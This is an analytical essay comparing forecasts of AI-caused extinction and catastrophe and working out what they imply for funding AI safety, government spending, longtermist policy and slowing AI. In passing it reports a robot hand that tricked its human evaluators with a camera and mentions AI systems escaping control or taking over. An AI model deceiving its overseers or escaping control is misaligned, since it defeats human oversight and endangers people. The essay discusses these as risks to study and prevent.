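In the tournament, the first part mattered more. Afterwards, 78 superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports a median of 1%, compared with 0.225% without that assumption. With the assumption, the median for 2200 was 3%. Someone who is almost certain that AGI will exist by 2070 should therefore take the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 to be about 1%, not 0.38%.

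Even that correction could be too small, because AGI arriving in 2028 instead of 2069 would leave almost no time to prepare. In the panel's ninth wave, optimists and pessimists both argued that faster progress raises the risk by giving policy and society less time to adapt. The four AI models also raised their estimates when they assumed faster progress. Each model predicted how capable the best AI would be in six months, then assumed a result at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. Its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by 42%.

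Errors about AI's abilities undermine the short-range estimates most. In 2022, superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, while experts gave 9%. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction by 2030 is easier to defend if AGI is that unlikely. But some serious forecasters now expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027, which makes such a low estimate much harder to defend.

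The errors also weaken the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly. So far, that assumption has worked well for GDP and employment but badly for what AI systems can do. Extinction would require an enormous physical change in the world, which is more like the economic effects that forecasters got right, but it would depend on the AI abilities that they got wrong. It seems reasonable to raise the superforecasters' long-run estimate of extinction by 2100 by a factor of three to five, to between 1% and 2%. Their record alone doesn't justify a figure as high as 20%.

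### How wording changes very small estimates

Some evidence also suggests that the estimates might be too high. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of a million, enough to turn 1% into 1 in 100 million.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that people usually see percentages between 5 and 95, and associate long odds with lotteries. If so, asking for percentages pushes tiny estimates up. An employee of the institute thought the effect on tournament participants was probably smaller, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts already had views. The reader agreed, but said that even a thousandfold drop in their estimates would completely change the results. Researchers could test this by asking superforecasters and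 AI experts the same questions once as percentages and once as odds.

Still, there is a limit to how low a sensible estimate can go. Suppose someone is 99.9% confident in the reasoning that leads to a risk of one in a million, and believes the risk is 1% if that reasoning is wrong. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a mistake. To stay close to one in a million, a forecaster has to be almost certain of having made no important error, and the forecasts of AI's abilities don't support that much confidence.

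For the same reason, the differences between 0.12%, 0.2% and 0.38% shouldn't affect a decision. All three amount to a few chances in a thousand, and a change in the question's wording could easily move any of them by more than those differences.

### Which number should a decision use?

Someone who thinks that superforecasters are probably right could simply use 0.38%. But expected value depends on every estimate that might be right, not only on the most likely one. Suppose a donor gives a 90% chance that 0.38% is correct and a 10% chance that the concerned group's 20% is. The expected risk is

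(0.9 × 0.38%) + (0.1 × 20%) = 2.3%.

About 85% of that total comes from the estimate the donor thinks is probably wrong. The next table shows how the result changes with the weight given to the 20% estimate.

| Weight on the 20% estimate | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.38% |
| 1% | 0.58% |
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 10.2% |

The main reason to average is that the expected number of lives a programme saves is proportional to the risk. If an engineer is 90% sure that a bridge is safe, but thinks it has a 20% chance of collapse if she is wrong, she should put the overall chance of collapse at 2%. If she used only the more likely assessment, she would ignore nearly all of the danger.

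One objection is that the answer depends almost entirely on how much weight the concerned group gets, and nobody knows how to choose that weight. Moving from 1% to 10% trust in the group quadruples the expected risk, and few people can say which figure is closer to their own view. Extreme opinions also gain a lot of influence. A donor who gives 2% weight to someone certain of extinction adds nearly two percentage points to their risk estimate.

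Averaging the superforecasters' 0.38% with 20% may also count the same doubt twice. The superforecasters in the tournament had read and discussed the experts' arguments, and their estimate was supposed to include the chance that those arguments were correct. Averaging makes sense only if the donor has a reason to think that they gave that chance too little weight. Their poor record of predicting AI's abilities is one reason, though a limited one. Carlsmith faced a similar problem in deciding how far to lower his own estimate after seeing the superforecasters' numbers. He lowered it somewhat, but not by much, because he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was, and he didn't find the superforecasters' written arguments persuasive.

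The method of averaging matters too. One alternative is to take the weighted geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging their logarithms. The odds are about 0.0038 for a risk of 0.38% and 0.25 for a risk of 20%, so the calculation is

0.0038^0.9 × 0.25^0.1 ≈ 0.0058,

or a risk of about 0.58%. That is only a quarter of the 2.3% from ordinary averaging with the same weights. The geometric method is reasonable when two groups are making noisy estimates from the same evidence and a similar picture of the world. The ordinary average is better when they have rival pictures and at most one can be right. The disagreement over AI looks more like the second case, because weeks of discussion barely moved either side and each started from different assumptions about how the world works.

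Even when 2.3% is the right expected risk, multiplying it by a programme's average effectiveness may give the wrong benefit. A programme might remove 1% of the risk if the superforecasters are right, but only 0.1% if the concerned group is right, because aligning AI would then be much harder. With the 90% and 10% weights, it would reduce the risk by about 0.0054 percentage points. If it removed 1% in both cases, the reduction would be 0.023 points, more than four times as much. A donor should therefore calculate the benefit under each view before averaging. The concerned group also expects AI to take over much sooner, so on the present-person view the lives at stake count for more if that group is right.

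The economist and writer Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number for a question with so many parts. The estimates do deserve less trust than their precision suggests. But someone who refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to fund work to reduce it, and the right choice depends on whether the risk is above or below some level.

For the chance of extinction by 2100, 0.4% is a fair figure for testing whether a conclusion holds if the superforecasters are right. About 2% is a better working estimate for someone who mostly trusts them but considers their record on AI. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters estimated about 2% in 2022, and the panel's experts now estimate 5%, or 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid.

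## Which AI priorities survive at superforecaster-level risk?

In 2022 the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. At that risk, Lifland's $3 billion programme saves the life of someone alive today for about $9,900. At 0.12%, the median forecast among the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the cost rises to about $31,000. Grants like the one for mosquito nets in the Congo save a life for $4,100, so a donor who counts only present people should choose global health at either level of risk.

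At the 0.38% estimate, AI safety appears slightly cheaper per life saved than a marginal global health grant ($11,000), but only because the calculation assumes the catastrophe would happen tomorrow. The superforecasters expected nearly all of that risk to fall after 2050, so extinction would on average destroy only about a quarter of the years of life that today's population has left. After adjusting for this, the programme costs about $890 per year of life, compared with $68 for the Congo grant and $183 for the marginal one.

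A donor who gives 10% weight to the concerned group's 20% estimate has an expected risk of 2.3%. The cost per life then falls to about $1,600, less than the Congo grant's. If the risk is spread evenly to 2100, the cost is $94 per year of life, which makes AI safety more cost-effective than the marginal grant but less so than the Congo one. In March 2026, Metaculus users' mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, and Growiec and Prettner report that about 3 percentage points of this came from AI. If that 3% risk is also spread evenly, the cost is $72 per year of life, almost the same as the Congo grant's.

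These results depend on Lifland's assumption that $3 billion removes 1% of the risk. If returns have since fallen tenfold, every cost above is ten times higher, and global health is more cost-effective in every case. An unusually good project that removes 1% of the risk for $300 million would cost about $89 per year of life even if the risk is only 0.38%, half the cost of the marginal grant. At low risk estimates, a donor focused on people alive today therefore has a case for funding particular AI projects, but not AI safety in general.

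### What a government should still buy

A 0.38% risk spread evenly to 2100 is about 0.05% per decade. That is well below the break-even risk in Jones's model, which is 0.24% on the reading most favourable to spending and 2.4% if people pay in all ten years.

The result doesn't depend on the shape of Jones's curve. Removing the whole 0.05% risk would save about 170,000 American lives in expectation, worth $1.7 trillion at $10 million each. Spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade would cost about $3.1 trillion, nearly twice what even a perfectly effective programme would be worth to Americans.

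A $10 billion programme is much easier to justify. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, it has to cut the decade's 0.05% risk by about 0.0016 percentage points, or 3% of that risk. Their figures assume that the catastrophe kills five in nine people. If it killed everyone, the required cut would be a little under 2%.

But the superforecasters expected little of the risk to fall before 2030. They put the chance of extinction by then at 0.0001%, or one in a million. Eliminating that risk would save 330 American lives in expectation, worth $3.3 billion, so a $10 billion programme would cost more than it is worth if its benefits ended in 2030.

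Research done this decade could also reduce later risks. If the $10 billion programme removed 1% of the total 0.38% risk up to 2100, it would save about 12,500 American lives, worth $125 billion before discounting. If we count only the years that people alive today have left and discount at 3% a year, the benefit falls to roughly $13 billion, only slightly more than the programme's cost. At a 7% discount rate, the benefit is less than the cost.

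The 2.3% average is about 0.31% per decade if spread evenly. At that level, the $10 billion programme needs to remove only 0.5% of the risk. Spending 1% of GDP every year would require removing about 30% of the risk, which is far more than anyone has shown spending can achieve. In Jones's model, some spending is still worthwhile at 0.31%, but on the favourable reading the best amount is a single payment of about 3% of one year's GDP.

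### Disasters that leave most people alive

So far these tests have covered only extinction. Superforecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and disasters short of extinction account for at least about a third of the expected deaths from that risk. If those disasters would kill half of humanity on average, their share rises to 70%.

Survivable catastrophes make up an even larger share of the expected loss when we count years of life, because the superforecasters expected them sooner than extinction. They placed about 40% of the risk of a survivable catastrophe before 2050, compared with 8% of the extinction risk. Survivable catastrophes therefore account for at least 43% of the years of life that people alive today stand to lose, and nearly 80% if such a catastrophe would kill half of humanity.

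The next table gives the cost per year of life if Lifland's $3 billion removes 1% of the risk of every AI catastrophe, including those that people survive. It accounts for when the forecasters expect the catastrophes to happen. The first row uses the 2022 superforecasters' figures for extinction and smaller catastrophes together. The other rows use medians from the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel. These experts gave no separate figure for extinction, so those rows use the death toll in the column heading for every catastrophe.

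| Forecast for 2100 | If a tenth of humanity dies | If half dies |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022, 2.13% | $510 | $190 |
| Experts in 2026, slow AI progress, 2% | $910 | $180 |
| Experts in 2026, overall, 5% | $400 | $80 |
| Experts in 2026, rapid AI progress, 10% | $180 | $35 |

Including survivable disasters cuts the cost of AI safety at superforecaster-level risk from $890 to between $190 and $510 per year of life, which is still more than the Congo grant costs. AI safety beats the grant only under the experts' forecast for rapid progress, and only if about half of humanity would die, in which case it costs $35 per year of life. If returns have fallen by the factor of 18 that a logarithmic curve implies, that $35 becomes $630, and AI safety costs more than the grant in every row.

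The same forecasts give more support to government spending. The experts' overall 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 implies at least 99,000 expected American deaths, and preventing them would be worth about $1 trillion. A $10 billion programme would therefore be worth its cost if it removed 1% of the risk, or 0.3% if AI progress is rapid. Spending 1% of GDP a year until 2030 would cost more than $1.2 trillion. If a catastrophe would kill only a tenth of Americans, that would exceed the benefit even if the spending eliminated the risk. If it would kill half, the spending would have to remove about a quarter of the risk to be worthwhile.

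Much smaller disasters are far more likely than extinction, but they add less to expected deaths. The 2026 panel's superforecasters gave a 70% chance by 2050 to a harm event that could kill as few as 50 people. The 30 million expected deaths from extinction equal the deaths from 600,000 events that each kill 50 people. A disaster would have to kill tens or hundreds of millions of people to rival extinction in this calculation.

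The comparison is different for the next few years. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, which implies 8,000 expected deaths worldwide. A disaster that kills a million people would add 10,000 expected deaths if its probability were 1%.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the survey of 272 experts, reports much higher probabilities for disasters of roughly this size. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming organisations and governments take no new precautions. These estimates can't be converted into expected deaths, because a catastrophic outcome could involve more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. They are also hard to reconcile with the 2026 panel, whose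 medians imply only about a one-in-six chance of even the 50-death event by 2031.

### Which work this favours

The panel's forecasters most often expected a major harm event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people using AI as a weapon. For someone concerned with people alive today, this list is a better guide to near-term priorities than extinction scenarios are.

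Protection against pandemics has the strongest case. Shulman and Thornley describe measures such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the viral families most likely to cause pandemics, and safer laboratories. All of these would help against pathogens designed with AI, as well as those that escape from laboratories or come from animals. A government can justify much of the cost from the record of past pandemics, so the work is worthwhile even if the AI forecasts are far too high.

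Cybersecurity also addresses losses that are already on record. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 total. The median expert on the panel expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. A $10 billion programme that prevented a tenth of these losses for ten years would save about $21 billion, even if annual losses stayed at their 2025 level. Protecting hospitals or power grids from attack could also save lives.

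Useful work on infrastructure includes testing AI systems before operators rely on them and keeping manual controls that work when those systems fail. For nuclear weapons, Shulman and Thornley's proposals include a commitment to keep AI out of command and control. Such a commitment costs little and addresses a disaster that could kill billions of people without causing human extinction.

Some technical safety research remains a priority. Shulman and Thornley mention a robot hand that used a camera trick to make its human evaluators think it was doing its task. Methods that catch such deception might one day prevent a takeover, and they could also stop an AI system from hiding a fault in a power station. The case for work with both uses can include the whole 2.13% risk, plus the much larger chance of smaller accidents.

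Low risk estimates most weaken the case for work that pays off only if AI systems far beyond human ability escape control late this century. The superforecasters think this is unlikely and that most of the risk lies far in the future, so few of the people it would kill are alive now. Concern for people alive today still gives some reason to fund a small, promising research group on the problem, but little reason to fund a large programme.

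The favoured work targets more likely disasters, but money may not easily prevent them. The experts in the MIT survey thought that practical, cost-effective precautions would reduce the severity of harm from AI. Even with these, they put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% for weapons and cyberattacks, and above 5% for every risk in the survey.

### Would superforecasters themselves fund AI safety?

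The tournament's participants seemed to disagree with these conclusions. Organisers asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. Hadshar reports that both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI one.

The questions only covered choices among existential risks, so a superforecaster could give AI the largest share and still prefer to spend the money on mosquito nets. The answers also concerned additional money in 2022, when the field was much smaller. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks. Superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share and AI the second largest. They apparently saw AI as neglected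 at the time, which is a weaker reason to prioritise it after several years of rapid growth in funding.

### What only the long future supports

The case for refuges depends almost entirely on concern for the long future. Refuges are large, well-equipped shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley call them pure longtermist goods because they do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects.

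The tournament's superforecasters put the total risk of extinction by 2100, from all causes, at 1%. At that risk, a refuge for 10,000 people would save at most 100 present lives in expectation, even if it always worked and was always full. Marginal global health grants could save as many for $1.1 million. But if the refuge also gave humanity a one-in-ten chance of recovering from an event that would otherwise have caused extinction, it would save 100 billion future lives in expectation, based on the estimate of 100 trillion future people. The case for a refuge may be weaker for AI than for pathogens, since a hostile AI system might still be operating when the survivors came out.

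Precautions that require large sacrifices from people alive today also need concern for the long future to justify them. Shulman and Thornley describe a strong longtermist policy, which treats the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. A government with that policy might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that pose even very small risks, and build underground or remote colonies whose residents are permanently cut off from everyone else. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions or medical care. Slowing AI development could also require large sacrifices, though that depends on what people alive today would gain from AI.

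The two views also rank disasters differently. On the superforecasters' figures, a project that removes 1% of the AI extinction risk saves people alive today about 3.4 million years of life, while a project that removes 1% of the risk of survivable AI catastrophes saves them between 2.5 million and 12.7 million years. Someone with the present-person view could reasonably choose either. But reducing extinction risk also makes possible 3.8 billion future lives in expectation, so a longtermist should choose that project unless the survivable disasters would do lasting damage.

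Nuclear war is the clearest case. Toby Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at only 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley assume that a full-scale war would kill at least 5 billion people, mostly through famine, though some scientists doubt the climate effects would be that severe. A 5% chance of at least 5 billion deaths amounts to at least 250 million expected deaths.

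Ord's 10% estimate for AI implies up to 800 million expected deaths among people alive today, so AI comes first whether we focus on them or on the long future. If the AI risk is 0.38% instead, expected deaths from extinction fall to 30 million, about an eighth of the nuclear total. A longtermist who accepted a 0.38% risk from AI and a 0.1% risk from nuclear war would still give AI nearly four times the priority. Lowering the AI estimate therefore makes the two views disagree about which risk comes first.

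The superforecasters' own figures lead to the same split. The table combines the medians Hadshar reports for 2100 with two assumptions about how many people die in a catastrophe short of extinction.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Expected deaths if a tenth die | Expected deaths if half die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 44 million | 100 million |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 37 million | 163 million |
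| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 7 million | 32 million |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 8 million | 40 million |

Superforecasters put the extinction risk from AI at 5 times that from nuclear weapons and 38 times that from engineered pathogens. AI and nuclear weapons are close in expected deaths, and nuclear weapons rank first if a catastrophe would kill half of humanity. Natural pathogens, which longtermists tend to treat as a minor threat, matter slightly more than engineered ones by that measure. The pathogen figures deserve less weight because they come from a single survey after the tournament, without the team discussions behind the other forecasts.

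Longtermists have some reason to worry about nuclear war beyond the 0.1%. A war that humanity survived could leave it less able to cope with other dangers, and Shulman and Thornley note that it could also make the societies that shape the future worse. These effects narrow the gap, but nobody knows by how much.

### Would a cost-benefit policy reduce existential risk by "almost as much"?

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists shouldn't worry much about such differences in politics. They say that if a government funded every measure against catastrophe that passed a cost-benefit test, it would reduce existential risk "by almost as much" as it would with a strong longtermist policy.

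They give two reasons. First, many of the best ways to reduce existential risk also save the lives of people alive today at low cost, so a cost-benefit policy would fund them anyway. Second, extra spending brings steeply diminishing returns, partly because measures overlap.

They illustrate overlap with two measures against engineered pathogens, each of which would halve a 1% risk if used alone. Paying biomedical researchers to do safer work would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a monitoring network would halve the chance that an outbreak became an existential catastrophe. Together the measures would remove 0.75 percentage points of risk rather than 1, because the second would halve only the risk left by the first.

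The example supports the claim only if the cost-benefit policy funds most of the measures. If both pass the cost-benefit test, the longtermist government has no further measures to fund. If only one passes, the cost-benefit policy removes 0.5 of a possible 0.75 points of risk, or two-thirds. If neither passes, it removes none. Shulman and Thornley's starting risk of 1.85% per decade is high enough for many measures to pass.

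On the logarithmic curve, each doubling of the AI safety budget removes 1% of the original risk. Suppose a longtermist government spends 1% of GDP for ten years, or $3.1 trillion. That is nearly 15 doublings from $100 million, so it removes about 15% of the risk. The table compares this spending with the budget that cost-benefit analysis would recommend at lower risks, valuing each American life at $10 million.

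| AI risk over the decade | Cost-benefit budget | Share of risk removed | Compared with the longtermist policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $480 billion | 12% | 82% as much |
| 0.31% (the 2.3% average) | $148 billion | 11% | 71% as much |
| 0.05% (superforecasters, spread evenly) | $24 billion | 8% | 53% as much |
| 0.0001% (superforecasters, by 2030) | No increase | 0% | Nothing |

It is fair to say that the cost-benefit policy achieves "almost as much" as the longtermist one at a 1% risk, but at 0.05% it achieves only about half as much. The drop is more sudden on Jones's curve. Below the break-even point, cost-benefit analysis recommends no spending, while in his baseline a longtermist government could still remove up to half of the risk.

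Shulman and Thornley illustrate their claim with a graph of different measures rather than deriving it from a calculation like this one. They describe the positions on the graph as provisional and the graph as not to scale. The logarithmic curve is also an assumption. If a few cheap projects could provide nearly all the benefit, a small budget would be enough and the claim would hold even at very low risks.

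Their reply on nuclear war has the same problem. They accept that a longtermist government would move some money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics, but they expect this to make little difference because a government using cost-benefit analysis would already have funded the best work on both. At superforecaster-level risk, it would probably still have funded the best pandemic work, since ordinary outbreaks justify so much of it. It is less likely to have funded the best AI work, because some good projects fail a cost-benefit test when the risk is low.

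Cooperation between countries would narrow the gap between the two policies. A group of countries that together counted four times as many lives, at the same value per life, could justify spending $98 billion on a 0.05% risk instead of $24 billion. With those two extra doublings of spending, the cost-benefit policy would remove about two-thirds as much risk as the longtermist one.

### Paying for the future because citizens want to

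Shulman and Thornley propose to include refuges in a cost-benefit policy by counting altruistic willingness to pay, the amount that citizens would give up to uphold their moral commitments. Refuges save so few present lives that they otherwise seem to have no place in such a policy. But a citizen may want humanity to survive after their death and be willing to pay a little extra tax for it, just as someone may pay to preserve a wilderness they will never visit.

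The idea comes from the legal scholars Posner and Sunstein, who argue that people are worse off when a government acts against their moral commitments, so the calculation should include what they would pay to have those commitments honored. The US Department of Justice has already used this method. When it assessed rules on access to public buildings, it noted that the benefits would exceed the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay only pennies each, on average, for disabled access.

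If 330 million Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for pure longtermist goods, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. Shulman and Thornley think that is enough to build extensive refuges. The spending would be consistent with counting only present people, because it would give them something they want. This reasoning would not persuade a private donor who cares only about saving present lives.

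One objection is that altruistic preferences should cancel out, since people who care about others' benefits presumably also care about what others pay. Shulman and Thornley accept this for benefits to fellow taxpayers, but point out that future generations won't pay for the refuges we build. A second objection is that people who value the future can give to charity. But many citizens may be willing to contribute only if everyone else does too, and a tax can ensure that everyone contributes.

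The $5 is only an illustration. The evidence behind it is a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. That rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. These answers suggest that longtermist arguments can change minds, but respondents didn't have to give anything up to say that extinction is uniquely bad.

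A low risk reduces the value of lives saved, but it doesn't directly reduce the $1.65 billion, which depends on how much citizens are willing to pay. They might offer less if they learned that superforecasters put the risk at a few chances in a thousand, or they might see $5 as a reasonable price for insurance at almost any risk. Either way, the sum is small beside the spending that longtermists could justify. Spending 1% of GDP would cost each American about $940 a year.

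Shulman and Thornley ask longtermists to persuade citizens to value the future more, but not to lobby for spending beyond what cost-benefit analysis and altruistic willingness to pay can justify. They argue that longtermists should respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and that people may otherwise fear that longtermists would use the government to impose heavy burdens on the present generation. When the risk is high, longtermists give up little by accepting this limit, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies most of what they want. But at the superforecaster-level risk of 0.05% per decade, they would give up nearly half of the reduction in AI risk that a 1%-of-GDP programme could achieve.

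## Does a low risk turn the present-person view against slowing AI down?

A government can pay for safety research without delaying AI's benefits. Slowing AI down, for example by pausing work on the most powerful systems, might also reduce the risk, but it would delay any benefits. During the delay, some people alive today would die of diseases that advanced AI could have cured. On the present-person view, those deaths count fully against the delay, and when the risk is low, they can outnumber the lives the delay saves.

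### The break-even for a year's delay

About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a fraction f of those deaths as soon as it arrived. Delaying it by a year would then cost the lives of f × 0.75% of humanity. If the delay also lowered the risk of extinction by Δ percentage points, it would save Δ% of humanity in expectation. It therefore saves more lives than it costs only if

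Δ > f × 0.75.

If AI would end all deaths, a year's delay must cut the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, so even a delay that made AI perfectly safe would lose about twice as many lives as it saved. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay would have to cut the risk by more than 0.075 points. The table shows what share of the risk a year's delay would have to remove.

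| Risk from AI | If AI would end all deaths | If AI would prevent a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics in the 2023 project) | More than all of it | 63% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | More than all of it | 20% |
| 1% (superforecasters, assuming AGI by 2070) | 75% | 7.5% |
| 2.3% (the average with 10% weight on the concerned group) | 33% | 3.3% |
| 20% (concerned group) | 3.8% | 0.4% |

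An AI that could end all deaths would surely count as AGI, so someone who expects benefits on that scale should use a risk of 1% rather than 0.38%. Even at 1%, a year's delay would have to remove three-quarters of the risk to break even for people alive today.

Counting lives leaves out how many years each person would gain. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI cured their diseases but did nothing about ageing, each might gain 15 years, whereas extinction would take 44.5 years from the average person. The bar for an AI that prevented all of a year's deaths would then be about 0.25 points instead of 0.75. If AI stopped ageing as well, everyone would have the same long life to lose, and the bar would return to about 0.75.

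It also leaves out how well people live. Suppose AI saved no lives but made every year of life twice as good. The average person's remaining 44.5 years would be worth 89 ordinary ones, and a year's delay would lose them one of those 89. The delay would have to cut the risk by 1.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, even though it would cause no deaths.

The date also matters, because the superforecasters put most of the risk after 2050. Between 30 and 70 years from now, the people alive today will die at an average rate of about 3.7% a year. If AI would end all deaths, a one-year delay in that period would have to cut the risk by almost five times as much as a one-year delay now to be worthwhile for them.

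### Bostrom's models of when to launch

In his 2026 paper on optimal timing, Bostrom takes the present-person view and considers when to launch superintelligence. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence isn't safe either.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, on the assumption that everyone would then have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

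(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97.1%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33.3%. Bostrom told a commenter that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on this basis, because the model leaves out so much. At a risk of 0.38%, though, the conclusion doesn't need extraordinary benefits. That risk costs the average person about eight weeks of life, so launching beats never launching if AI would add more than that.

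The more realistic question is how long to wait. In Bostrom's next model, safety work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying. Waiting is worthwhile for roughly as long as the risk falls by more percentage points a year than the percentage of people who die. The longest waits are worthwhile when the initial risk is high and safety work proceeds at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if the work is very slow and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

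The table gives the best wait when safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | 1% initial risk | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | No wait | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life is twice as good after the launch | No wait | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years |
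| Extra years matter less the longer one lives | No wait | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting future years lengthens the wait because most of the extra years are far away. Diminishing returns also lengthen it, since someone who cares less about their thousandth year than their fiftieth has less reason to gamble. At a risk of 1%, neither makes any difference to the wait.

The waits at higher risks are probably too short. Bostrom gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, about 1 in 40, so that people have 40 years left on average. Among 8 billion people, that means about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. With the real death rate, the eight-month wait in the first row becomes about 11 years, or closer to 9 allowing for the aging of today's population. But the correction doesn't justify delay at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Even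 a brief pause would then be worthwhile only if safety work were removing the risk at a rate of more than 80% a year.

Bostrom also considers a burst of safety progress once AGI exists and researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the following year, and 5% a year for the next five. The best pause is then 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20%, 3.6 months if it is 5%, and zero if it is 1%. When Bostrom also lets the decision-maker choose how fast to reach AGI, the best choice is often to get there sooner and then pause.

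At a known risk of 1% or less, only the first half of that advice holds. But developers won't know the risk. In another model, they start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, and learn more from periodic safety tests. With the same burst of progress, the best policy waits 1.4 years on average even when the true risk is 1%. People confident in the superforecasters' estimate would wait less, but they should still want tests that could prove them wrong.

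Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It could come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when a pause would help more, or it could push AI development into military programmes. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its head start for extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

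Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks a similar question about income. In the paper's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year it runs. The best time to stop depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, at a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead, society shouldn't start in either case.

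In the second model, society either adopts AI and immediately faces a one-time risk, or never adopts it. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for 10% growth, with and without medical advances that halve the death rate and raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| What each doubling of income adds | Growth alone | Growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same wellbeing each time | 35% | 57% |
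| Half as much as the last doubling | 4.9% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last doubling | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite income would raise the 4.9% only to 7.1%. Longer lives make far more difference because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as the risk. A rich person gains little from more money but can still gain a lot from another century of life.

All of these limits are well above 0.38%, so at that level of risk the extra income alone would justify adopting AI. The model also counts people born later, so it isn't a pure version of the present-person view. It doesn't test a delay either, and Jones accepts that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered.

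Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, models a six-month pause that cuts the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% but slows economic growth from 30% a year to 2% while it lasts. The pause made people worse off in most of the cases Houlden tried. It helped only when extra income kept much of its value and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%.

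### What do forecasters expect AI to do for health?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts of AI's benefits are much more modest than Bostrom's 1,400 years. The panel made them in its tenth wave, in June and July 2026, and they appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

| Median expert forecast | Recent figure | If AI progress is slow | If it is rapid |
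|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 | 85 | 95 |

The difference for the three diseases is about 1.1 million deaths a year, less than 2% of all deaths. Many forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would be a key factor in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep these death rates high. Others thought AI might save lives by reducing poverty.

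The life-expectancy forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much a year's delay must reduce extinction risk to break even for people alive today. Ten extra years over an 85-year life come to about six weeks for each year lived with better medicine. If that whole gain arrived at once, and the rest of the world shared it, the average person would lose six weeks of life from a year's delay and 44.5 years from extinction. The delay would therefore have to cut the risk by about 0.26 percentage points. If the gain builds up evenly until 2100 instead, people alive today will on average receive about 60% of it, and the required reduction falls to 0.16 points.

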